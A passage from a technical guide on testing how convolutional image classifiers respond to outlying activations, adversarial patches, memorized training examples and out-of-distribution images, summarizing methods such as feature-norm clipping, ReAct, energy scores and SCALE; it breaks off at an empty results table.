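Removing only the filter from the complete version increases the noise 58-fold, and removing only the bias increases it 50-fold. Removing both increases it about 150-fold, far less than the almost 3,000-fold increase that multiplying the two effects would suggest. The filter by itself reduces noise only threefold. Its effect looks larger when the bias is present because the filter brings the noise below the threshold. When components are removed one at a time, each appears responsible for what the two achieve together, so a tester who suspects two components has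 to measure all four combinations.

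## Testing the response to outlying pixels, patches and rare training examples

Suppose a feature map has 49 positions, with an activation of 1 at 48 of them and 98 at the remaining one. The table compares four ways of reducing the map to one number.

| Summary | All 49 positions at 1 | One position at 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (average pooling) | 1 | 2.98 |
| Maximum (max pooling) | 1 | 98 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
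| Mean after clipping each value at 2 | 1 | 1.02 |

In robust statistics, the breakdown point of a summary is the smallest share of the values that must be replaced to change the result by an arbitrarily large amount. With 49 values, replacing one is enough for the mean or the maximum, while the median requires replacing 25. If activations are clipped at 2 after a ReLU, their mean always stays between 0 and 2 and so never breaks down, but activations of 2 and 98 have the same effect on it.

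A network that averages out noise can still be sensitive to a single extreme value. Average pooling over 49 values reduces independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a standard deviation of 0.14, because the errors partly cancel. A single error of 97 has nothing to cancel it, so pooling only divides it by 49 and the mean changes by 1.98, about 14 times the typical change from the noise. A larger outlier changes the mean more, and ReLU sets no upper limit on activations. Weak Gaussian noise almost never produces such a value, so a good result in a noise test is little evidence that a network can resist outliers.

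Replacing the mean with the median would also have drawbacks. Under Gaussian noise, the median's standard deviation is about 25 percent larger than the mean's. The median also does not reflect any object that activates fewer than half of the positions.

Convolution offers some protection because each unit in an early layer reads only a few pixels. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) analyzes a related case in theory, a single layer of random units that each read $d$ of the $l$ inputs. One bad input reaches a given unit with probability $d/l$, so a few bad inputs affect only a minority of the units. But this limits the change in the output only if the affected units do not change too much, and ReLU units can change by any amount. Units in deeper layers also read much larger areas.

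### Changing pixels and patches

A tester can measure the response to local outliers as follows:

1. Select images that the network classifies correctly, and store their activations.
2. Set a few scattered pixels to black or white, or replace one small square. Use several sizes and random locations.
3. At each layer of interest, record the largest activation and the feature norm $\|f_{ij}\|$, which is the length of the vector of all channels' activations at position $(i,j)$.
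4. Measure how widely the change spreads. If $e_{ij}$ is the length of the change in the feature vector at each position, the effective number of affected positions is $(\sum e_{ij})^2/\sum e_{ij}^2$. It equals 1 if the whole change is at one position and 49 if all 49 positions change equally.
5. Record how many answers change and how far the correct class's logit falls relative to the highest of the others.
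6. Repeat everything with a patch of random pixels of the same size at the same location.

The random patch is needed as a control because any patch hides part of the image. If an optimized patch changes 60 percent of the network's answers and a random one changes 10 percent, hiding the object probably explains only a small part of the effect. A patch cut from another photograph is a useful second control, since random pixels contain more fine detail than ordinary objects.

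Scattered pixels and patches need separate tests even if they change the same number of pixels, because a filter that removes one can leave the other. A three-by-three median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, so it tolerates up to four bad pixels among the nine. With 4 percent of pixels set to black, as in the bird photographs of Rodner and colleagues, only about one neighborhood in 90,000 has five or more bad pixels. The same filter leaves a ten-by-ten patch almost intact, because bad pixels are the majority inside the patch. If the filter restores accuracy on images with scattered pixels, isolated extremes were causing the errors. The filter also removes fine detail, so the tester should apply it to clean images too and subtract any loss it causes.

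### Adversarial patches and feature norms

A universal adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a network give the same wrong answer when placed anywhere in any image. The attacker finds it by maximizing the average log-probability of a chosen class over many images and locations. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains why such a patch tends to produce very large feature norms in networks with average pooling.

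Let $\tilde f_{ij}$ be the clean feature vector at a position of the last feature map and $f^*_{ij}$ the change that the patch causes there. With $h\times w$ positions, the logit for class $y$ is

$$F(y)=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\big(\tilde f_{ij}+f^*_{ij}\big)^{\top}w_y+b_y .$$

A deep unit responds mainly to pixels near the center of the area it can read, so a small patch strongly affects only the positions near it. The other positions still support the correct class. To outweigh them in the average, the change near the patch has to be large. Yu and colleagues estimate how large:

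$$\frac{\max\|f^*_{ij}\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|\tilde f_{ij}\|}>\frac{hw}{\sqrt2\,n},\qquad n=\frac{\sum\|f^*_{ij}\|}{\max\|f^*_{ij}\|}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions the change would fill if it were equally strong at each. The smaller $n$ is, the larger the change must be.

For a ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5 percent of the image, the estimate came to 2.2. On a map of 49 positions, this corresponds to $n\approx16$. The derivation assumes that the network and the patch are aligned with the class weights as well as possible, which is never quite true, but 99.2 percent of the tested images exceeded the estimate. The average ratio rose from 1.05 at the end of the first group of residual blocks to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 in the last feature map. For the intermediate layers, they used the average change at the center of the patch. In the VGG-19 of Arora and colleagues, by contrast,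 the relative error from random noise shrank with depth.

To test whether the large norms cause the errors, Yu and colleagues limit them after each block of the network:

$$g_{ij}=f_{ij}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\alpha\,m}{\|f_{ij}\|}\right),\qquad m=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\|f_{ij}\|.$$

The vector keeps its direction, but its length cannot exceed $\alpha$ times the average length in the map. The layer has no learned parameters, but inserting it requires re-estimating the batch normalization statistics. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with $\alpha=1.1$ and a patch made with LaVAN, a standard patch attack.

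| Network | Clean images, no clipping | Patch, no clipping | Clean images, clipping | Patch, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.9% | 0.3% | 74.3% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 4.8% | 65.5% | 48.9% |

Clipping the norms restores most of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that large norms help cause the errors. Clipping also lowers accuracy on clean images by 3 to 6 points, so some large norms carry useful evidence. In one failure that Yu and colleagues show, a photograph of chocolate sauce is still misclassified after clipping. They suggest that the sauce's faint texture gave the correct class small feature norms, so even the clipped patch outweighed them.

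Yu and colleagues optimize each patch against the network with the clipping in place, so the 59.5 percent is a result against an attacker who knows about the clipping, though one who uses a standard attack objective. Other defenses have failed once attackers designed patches around them. For example, local gradient smoothing, which suppresses image regions with abrupt changes, left the ResNet-50 with 0.6 percent accuracy when the attacker took it into account.

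An attacker might still exploit the clipping rule, because its limit depends on the average norm, which the patch raises. In the map at the start of this section, $\alpha=1.1$ gives a limit of 3.28 and a clipped mean of 1.05. If the outlier grows from 98 to 9,800, the limit rises to 221 and the clipped mean to 5.49. One round of clipping thus reduces the influence of a very large value about 45-fold but does not improve the breakdown point, whereas clipping relative to the median norm would. Repeated clipping makes extreme values harder to reach, so this weakness may matter less in practice.

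An attacker can also spread the change over more positions, or optimize the patch for one image instead of making it universal. With $\alpha=1.0$, accuracy under attack fell from 58.3 to 55.4 percent for a patch four times as wide as it was high, and to 50.6 percent for a single-image patch. An independent attack designed to exploit the clipping rule would be a harder test.

A defense can also remove large values instead of limiting them. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks whose units have small receptive fields, so a patch has to create a small region of abnormally high values. For each class, it finds the window with the most evidence and masks it. When Yu and colleagues applied this method to an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy was 67.0 percent on clean images and 31.6 percent under the LaVAN attack. This comparison puts *PatchGuard* at a disadvantage, since units in a ResNet-50 have large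 receptive fields and the affected region can extend beyond the window. On CIFAR-10, the two defenses both reached 54.9 percent accuracy against LaVAN. Sun and colleagues clip activations to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

### A bright square on handwritten digits

Cohen and Gilmore tested ConwayNet, their network with lateral inhibition, on a simpler patch that no attacker had optimized. They pasted a bright square at a random location in MNIST test images and counted how many correct answers changed. They compared five shallow convolutional networks with lateral inhibition to five without it, all trained on clean images. Squares of up to six by six pixels changed fewer than 7 percent of the answers in both kinds of network. The difference appeared with larger squares:

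| Size of square | Answers changed, ordinary | Answers changed, lateral inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 | 21.3% | 17.0% |

They also used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among the input pixels by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The largest square, which covers about 13 percent of the image, received 49.0 percent of the attribution in the ordinary networks and 28.8 percent in those with lateral inhibition.

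The attribution differs much more than the answers do. In the ordinary networks, nearly half of the attribution fell on the square, yet almost four in five correct answers stayed the same. A patch can therefore receive a large share of the attribution without changing the classification. Some of the answers that did change may have changed because the square covered part of the digit. Testing a dark or random square of the same size would help measure this effect.

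The smaller response to the square fits the rule behind lateral inhibition. A pixel inside a solid white square has eight white neighbors, but the rule responds most when about three or five of the eight are white, so the rule may suppress the square's interior and pass mainly its edges. A patch with a different texture could avoid this suppression, so the result does not show resistance to adversarial patches.

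### Small groups with opposing effects on training

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, studied how rare training examples affect a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. They used gradient descent on the whole training set and tracked the loss of every image. After each step, they selected the images whose loss had risen or fallen the most and grouped them by eye.

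The selected images formed pairs of small groups that shared a prominent feature but required opposite responses to it. One pair was planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. If a training step strengthens the connection between blue and "plane", the loss falls for the planes and rises by a similar amount for the other objects. Another pair was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. As training continued, the losses of paired groups swung back and forth more and more widely, until they caused a spike in the average loss.

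The size of the training steps explains the swings. If the loss has curvature $\lambda$ along some direction of the weights, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=19$, the factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot the minimum but still converge to it. With $\lambda=21$, the factor is −1.1, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The limit between these cases is $\eta\lambda=2$, and training often stays close to it, which researchers call the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that the opposing groups are a direct cause of this behavior, because even a small change in how the network uses the shared feature greatly raises the loss of one group.

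Their explanation also suggests how one network can suppress noise and remain sensitive to outliers. Training weakens the influence of variation unrelated to the labels, because that variation does not help reduce the loss. But training can amplify a strong, unreliable feature such as a blue background. Early in training, the network lacks the finer features that distinguish birds from planes, so relying on the background is the quickest way to improve.

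Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this by passing a plain block of sky blue through the ResNet-18 during training. The block's feature norm grew rapidly at first. Its class probabilities then began to oscillate, mainly for "plane", and the norm slowly declined as the network learned to use other features. In a VGG-11 trained with a learning rate too small to cause this oscillation, the norms of these features kept growing. A larger learning rate may therefore reduce a network's dependence on strong but unreliable features, so tests of outlier sensitivity should report the learning rate. After the first few steps, nearly all of the curvature in the ResNet-18 was in the first convolutional layer, so that layer is a natural place to look for the source of the sensitivity.

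Rosenfeld and Risteski do not formally define an outlier or a feature, and their plots show twenty hand-picked images per group. Most of their experiments use the whole training set at every step, which is rare in practice. With batches of 128 images, the paired losses still moved in opposite directions, but less regularly. The blue block test measures how strongly the network responds to a color, but not how often that response causes errors on new photographs.

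*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) examines which images the oscillation affects. It shows that the oscillation produces a slow drift toward weights with lower curvature. The effect of this drift on a group of images $k$ with loss $\ell_k$ depends on

$$Q_k=\langle\nabla\ell_k,\nabla\lambda_1\rangle,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest curvature. If $Q_k$ is positive, reducing the curvature also reduces the loss of the group. If it is negative, the loss rises. The effect vanishes once the network fits the group so well that its gradient is close to zero. Rare groups whose gradients stay large should therefore feel the drift longer than common ones that the network learns early.

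### Memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turn the informal test for memorization, which compares models trained with and without an example, into a number. For training method $A$, dataset $S$ and example $i$, the memorization score is

$$\operatorname{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(S\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

If 95 percent of the networks trained with an image classify it correctly, but only 15 percent of those trained without it do, its score is 0.80.

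Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70 percent of the data. Each image is then missing from about 30 percent of the networks, so the same set of networks provides an estimate for every image. Removing each of 50,000 images in turn and retraining would take millions of runs. They trained 4,000 ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. The same method measures influence, the change in accuracy on a particular test image when a particular training image is included.

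On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. Images with high scores included unusual members of a class and images with wrong or ambiguous labels.

Feldman and Zhang used influence scores to trace the benefit to individual training images. They looked for pairs of same-class training and test images where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had that much influence.

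CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent on the whole test set and from 72.1 to 45.4 percent on the 888 images. The added errors on those images account for nearly all of the overall drop. Each memorized image thus helped with a few similar test images and had little effect on the others.

Part of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. Most of the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100. Recognizing a near-duplicate is less impressive than recognizing a rare variety of an object. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and in most of those the images looked alike but did not come from the same series.

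Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorization happens in the final classifier. They fixed the penultimate features of a ResNet-50 trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. The number of images with a memorization score of at least 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The fixed features already placed memorized images close to others of the same class, so most of the memorization was in the features. A search for the effects of rare examples should therefore cover the earlier layers as well as the class weights. The score measures only whether the answer is correct, so a high score alone does not show that an image produces extreme activations.

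Later work confirms the link between rarity and memorization. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models on random subsets of a dataset in which the digit 9 was rare. The ten most memorized 9s each appeared only once in the full training set. The paper's memorization scores measure the change in loss, so they can exceed 1. Their mean was 2.41 and their maximum 80.38, so the mean is a poor measure of the effect on the most affected examples.

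### When a strong response is correct

A rare feature may be the only evidence for a class. In the map of 49 positions, the value of 98 could come from a sticker or from a small bird that fills one position, and taking the median would discard it in either case.

The correct response to a feature can be large even if the feature is rare. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, and 90 percent of the images with a certain marking belong to one of them. The odds of that class are 1 to 99 before the marking is considered and 9 to 1 afterward. The log-odds should therefore rise by $\ln(9\times99)\approx6.8$, whether the marking appears in one image in 10,000 or one in 200. Limiting the activation enough to prevent this increase makes the network less accurate on images with the marking.

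In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training suppresses memorization. They gave every training image a fixed random label and trained an extra classifier to predict it from the penultimate features. Because the labels are unrelated to the images' content, the classifier can succeed only if the features identify individual images. They then used a penalty to change the features so that the labels were harder to predict.

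On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered the test accuracy of a wide residual network while its training accuracy stayed the same. On ImageNet, it raised the test accuracy of a transformer by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent. A transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also lost accuracy, so the architecture does not explain the difference. The number of training images per class may explain it, since ImageNet has about 1,280 and CIFAR-100 has 500. The penalty no longer helped when the network was trained on only a fraction of the ImageNet images. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few images, the penalty left the network unable to classify those classes correctly.

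Becker and colleagues suggest that when a class has few examples, their shared features may be accidental, so details of individual examples can be a better guide to new images. Memorizing wrong labels does not help in this way, and the penalty substantially improved test accuracy when Becker and colleagues added label noise to ImageNet. *APEX* (2026) similarly distinguishes unusual but valid examples, for which more data would reduce the uncertainty, from noisy examples, for which it would not.

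A tester can check whether a strong response is useful by collecting held-out images in which a feature is unusually active, replacing its activation with a typical value and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy will fall if the feature was providing evidence for the correct class and rise if the response was causing errors. Clipping and other defenses need the same comparison, with accuracy reported separately for rare classes, because an average over all images can hide a large loss on a small group.

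## Checking whether unfamiliar images produce extreme activations and false confidence

A network can be very confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and gave it printed letters. It classified the letters as digits with an average confidence of about 86 percent. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of about 91 percent on images from CIFAR-100, even though Abbasi and Gagné had left out the groups of classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10.

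Networks may be falsely confident on unfamiliar images because these images drive a few penultimate units to extreme values, much as an adversarial patch does, and those units then dominate the logits. Sun and colleagues tested this in *ReAct* by capping the activations of trained networks.

### Comparing and capping activations

The test needs a trained network, familiar images that it did not see in training, and at least one set of out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

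1. Run both sets through the network with batch normalization fixed, and store the penultimate activations.
2. Calculate each unit's mean and standard deviation, separately for familiar and OOD images.
3. Compare the upper tails. By definition, 1 percent of familiar activations exceed the familiar 99th percentile. If 5 percent of OOD activations exceed the same value, the OOD images have a heavier tail. Record the total activation and L2 norm of each image as well, because a heavier tail does not imply a larger total.
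4. Choose a cap $c$, usually a percentile of the familiar activations. Replace each activation $h_i$ with $\min(h_i,c)$ and recompute the logits.
5. Compare the network's confidence before and after capping on both sets, and its accuracy on the familiar images.
6. As a control, multiply all the activations of an image by one factor that lowers their total as much as the cap did. If confidence falls just as far, the high units have no special role.

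To see how the cap works, suppose a classifier has one class, with weights $(0.2,0.1,1.0)$ and no bias. An OOD image has features $(0.1,0.1,4)$, and a familiar image has features $(0.9,1.0,1.0)$.

| Cap | Logit, OOD image | Logit, familiar image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Without a cap on activations, a single unit makes the unfamiliar image's logit three times as high as the familiar image's. Capping activations at 1 gives the familiar image the higher logit without changing its activations. Lower caps also reduce the familiar image's activations, and at 0.1 the two images have the same logit.

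### The energy score, AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a score that is high for familiar images and low for OOD images. The network's confidence, the largest softmax probability, is the simplest choice, but it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits $(2,0)$ and $(12,10)$ both give a confidence of 0.88. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also reflects their overall level:

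$$S(x)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)} .$$

It is 2.13 for the first pair of logits and 12.13 for the second. The two scores are linked by $\log\max_k p_k=\max_k f_k-S$, so confidence subtracts the energy score from the largest logit and loses the information they share. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (Strictly, energy is $-S$, which is lower for familiar images. Papers differ on the sign, so a tester should check it before comparing scores.)

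Two measures summarize how well a score separates familiar images from OOD images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a lower value means OOD images tend to score higher. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that score above the threshold that 95 percent of familiar images exceed.

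A score can have a high AUROC and still produce many errors at that threshold. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 92 percent but the FPR95 is 36 percent. The two measures can also rank scores differently. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that using energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0 to 33.0 percent. On a set of texture photographs, it lowered the FPR95 from 59.3 to 52.8 percent but also lowered the AUROC from 88.5 to 85.2 percent.

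### The effect of capping on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, familiar images produced nearly the same mean activation in every unit of the penultimate layer. On out-of-distribution images, the mean varied much more between units, and was sharply higher in some. Images of pure Gaussian noise produced the same pattern. A network can therefore suppress noise added to a photograph and still respond with extreme activations to an image of pure noise.

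The cap was chosen using noise images, so the choice did not depend on the OOD images in the final test. The best cap was the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images, which was $c=1.00$. The table shows the FPR95 of the energy score with and without the cap. The OOD sets contain plants (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures.

| OOD images | FPR95, no cap | FPR95, capped |
|---|---|---|
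| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% |
| Average | 58.41% | 31.43% |

The average AUROC rose from 86.17 to 92.95 percent. ODIN, the best of the earlier methods that Sun and colleagues tested, had an average FPR95 of 56.48 percent. The gain was much smaller on textures than on the other sets, so highly activated units may explain less of the false confidence there.

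The benefit disappears if the cap is too low:

| Percentile | Cap $c$ | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
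| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

With a cap of 0.50, detection is worse than with no cap. At 0.06, most units have the same value for every image, and the network can hardly classify anything. The range of good values is narrow, since halving the best cap more than doubles the FPR95. The small loss of accuracy at $c=1.00$ is avoidable, because the network can classify an image with the original activations once the detector has accepted it.

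Capping improves detection less when the score is confidence than when it is energy. When Sun and colleagues used confidence as the score, capping lowered the average FPR95 only from 66.95 to 58.28 percent, probably because cutting a high unit can lower many logits together. An equal drop in all logits lowers the energy score by the same amount but does not change the softmax probabilities. A good energy result therefore doesn't prove that the network has become less confident, so a test for false confidence should report confidence itself.

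The gain also varies between networks and datasets. It was 17 points for MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 12 points for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 fell by less than 3 points, from 35.60 to 32.91 percent.

Capping works only near the end of the network. When Sun and colleagues capped the output of the first, second or third group of residual blocks in the ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 84.83, 76.25 and 63.87 percent, all worse than with no cap. They attribute this to early features such as edges, which look much the same in familiar and OOD images. Extreme values in earlier layers may still help detect OOD images even if they don't cause false confidence. *COMBOOD* (2026), for example, uses the largest and smallest values entering every activation layer as one of its signals.

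Sun and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. If a unit's activation before ReLU is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, capping lowers its average by

$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-(c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $\mu=0.5$ and $c=1$, the reduction is 0.04 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.20 for $\sigma=1$. If the distribution with $\sigma=1$ also has a longer upper tail, with the skew they use as an illustration, the reduction is 0.48. A cap thus removes more from OOD activations if those are more spread out and more skewed. The model takes this difference from observation and does not explain where it comes from.

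### Stored batch statistics as a possible cause

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization causes the high activations, because it normalizes OOD images with means and variances from the training data. Suppose a feature map has a stored mean of 1 and variance of 4, but on OOD images its mean is 5 and its variance is 36. Normalizing a value of 11 with the stored statistics gives $(11-1)/2=5$, whereas using the statistics of the OOD images would give $(11-5)/6=1$.

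To test the idea, they re-estimated the statistics on a batch of OOD images, as Schneider and colleagues did for corrupted images. The units in the penultimate layer then had nearly constant means and standard deviations, as they do on familiar images. The average AUROC rose from 86.2 to 97.1 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for capping. They call this an oracle because it requires advance information about which images are OOD, which a working detector does not have.

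The oracle result is strong evidence that the stored statistics contribute to the extreme activations, but weaker evidence about how much of the false confidence they explain. Re-estimating the statistics changes the network only for OOD images, so the familiar and OOD scores come from different versions of it. Re-estimation also removes anything the OOD images have in common, such as the green of a batch of plants, whether or not that feature caused an extreme activation. A good control is to re-estimate the statistics on batches of familiar images from a few similar classes. If their scores also fall sharply, part of the separation between familiar and OOD images comes from re-estimation itself.

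Capping also helps networks without stored batch statistics. On ImageNet, it lowered the average FPR95 from 66.28 to 51.58 percent with group normalization and from 50.34 to 26.80 percent with weight normalization, which rescales the weights instead of the activations. The improvement with weight normalization is nearly as large as the 27 points for batch normalization. So mismatched statistics can make the problem worse, but they are not necessary for it. Sun and colleagues suggest more generally that each of these networks has adapted to its training data, which leaves its response to other images uncontrolled.

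### ReLU networks far from the training data

ReLU is another possible source of extreme values because its output has no upper limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input far enough brings the network's confidence close to 1. The theorem covers networks with convolutional, fully connected and residual layers, and average or max pooling.

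The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within region $r$ the logits are $f(x)=V_r x+a_r$, with a fixed matrix $V_r$ and vector $a_r$. The argument then has three steps:

1. Start with an input $x$ and follow the ray $\beta x$ as $\beta$ grows. Because each region is convex, the ray passes through it at most once. Finitely many regions cover the infinite ray, so beyond some point the ray stays in a single region.
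2. Let $v_k$ be the row of $V_r$ for class $k$. In that last region, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ is $$f_k(\beta x)-f_l(\beta x)=\beta\,(v_k-v_l)^{\top}x+a_k-a_l .$$ If no two rows are equal, $(v_k-v_l)^{\top}x$ is zero only for exceptional inputs. For all others, the class with the largest $v_k^{\top}x$ has a lead that grows in proportion to $\beta$.
3. If there are $K$ classes and one leads all the others by at least $g$, its confidence is at least $$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-g}},$$ which approaches 1 as $g$ grows. With 1,000 classes, a lead of about 11.5 is enough for 99 percent.

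Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but it only delays this result. The energy score does not always help either, because it also grows without limit if the largest $v_k^{\top}x$ is positive.

For images, the theorem describes a tendency but does not guarantee it, because pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to inputs between 0 and 1. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal is not "far away" in the theorem's sense, because its pixel values fall in the same range as those of any other photograph. The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but only experiments can show whether real OOD images produce large activations.

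Capping the penultimate activations gives each logit a maximum, but that maximum can still be high. With 512 units capped at 1, if one class's weight is 0.05 larger than another's at every unit, its logit could lead by 25.6.

Hein and colleagues instead change the training by adding noise images to each batch and penalizing the network for being confident about them. Training on the noise images alone left the network highly confident at nearby points, so their full method uses PGD to find the most confident point near each noise image and penalizes the confidence there. This reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets.

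### High units and low totals

ReAct relies on the observation that OOD images produce unusually high activations. The theory behind SCALE, a later method from 2024, assumes instead that familiar images have the higher mean activation. The two claims seem to conflict, but one concerns the highest units and the other the whole layer. SCALE uses a ratio that measures how evenly the activation is spread:

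$$r=\frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_{i:\,h_i>P_p}h_i},$$

where $P_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the image's own activations. If a few units hold most of the total, $r$ is close to 1. SCALE multiplies every activation by $e^r$ before calculating the energy score, which raises the scores of images with evenly spread activation.

The table gives three invented images for a layer of 100 units. Its last column uses the 15 highest units in the denominator.

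| Image | Highest unit | Total | L2 norm | Total with a cap of 1 | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: 50 units at 1, 50 at 0.2 | 1 | 60 | 7.2 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Concentrated OOD: 2 units at 4, 98 at 0.1 | 4 | 17.8 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Flat OOD: 100 units at 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 3.0 | 30 | 6.7 |

The concentrated OOD image has by far the highest single activation, but its total activation and norm are smaller than the familiar image's. Its two high activations can still cause false confidence if some class has large weights on those units. Capping and SCALE both lower this image's score relative to the familiar one. The flat OOD image has a low norm and no high activations. Capping doesn't change it, but SCALE makes it look more familiar by multiplying its activations by about 790, compared with 55 for the familiar image.

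Both patterns occur in real networks. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) found that $r$ was clearly higher for familiar images than for OOD images in an ImageNet ResNet-50, so OOD activation was more concentrated. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) sorted each image's activations from highest to lowest and averaged them across images at each rank. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the highest activations were higher on every OOD set than on familiar images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest activations were lower on OOD images and the lowest were higher, as in the flat example. This fits the small benefit that Sun and colleagues found from capping on CIFAR-10.

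Guglielmo and Masana also tested whether detection needs differences in activation size. Their method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), averages the sorted activations of familiar images into one profile, then replaces each of an image's activations with the profile value of the same rank. Every image ends up with the same maximum, total and norm, so only the order of the units can distinguish familiar from OOD images. Even so, the average AUROC rose from 84.0 to 86.6 percent for the ImageNet ResNet-50 and stayed about the same for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The norm may carry useful information, but a detector can do as well as the ordinary energy score without it.

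They then split the method into two parts. One only lowers activations above the profile, as a cap does, and the other only raises activations below it. On ImageNet, each part improved the average AUROC by about 2 points. If high activations were the whole problem, it would be hard to explain why raising low ones helps, since that leaves the high ones in place.

The effect on the energy scores also differs from the explanation by Sun and colleagues, in which capping lowers OOD scores more than familiar ones:

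| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Familiar: mean ± standard deviation | OOD: mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 17.16 ± 4.38 | 12.31 ± 2.48 |
| High activations lowered | 16.16 ± 3.29 | 11.85 ± 1.96 |

Lowering the high activations reduced the mean for familiar images more than the mean for OOD images, so the gap between them shrank by about 11 percent. Detection improved because the scores became less variable, with standard deviations 25 and 21 percent smaller. This does not refute the explanation for ReAct, which applies one cap to all units instead of matching a profile. But it does mean that better detection after capping is not enough to show that OOD images had more extreme activations, so the upper tails still need to be compared directly.

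### ASH, SCALE and later methods

ASH, a method from 2023, also changes the penultimate activations of a trained network. Its best-known version, ASH-S, zeroes activations below a chosen percentile for each image and multiplies the rest by $e^r$. SCALE keeps the low activations. Neither method needs training data, but Guglielmo and Masana note that ReAct, ASH and SCALE all have a setting that testers usually tune on a separate set of OOD images.

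OpenOOD is a benchmark with fixed datasets and trained networks for comparing such methods. The table shows the average AUROC that Guglielmo and Masana reported on its OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
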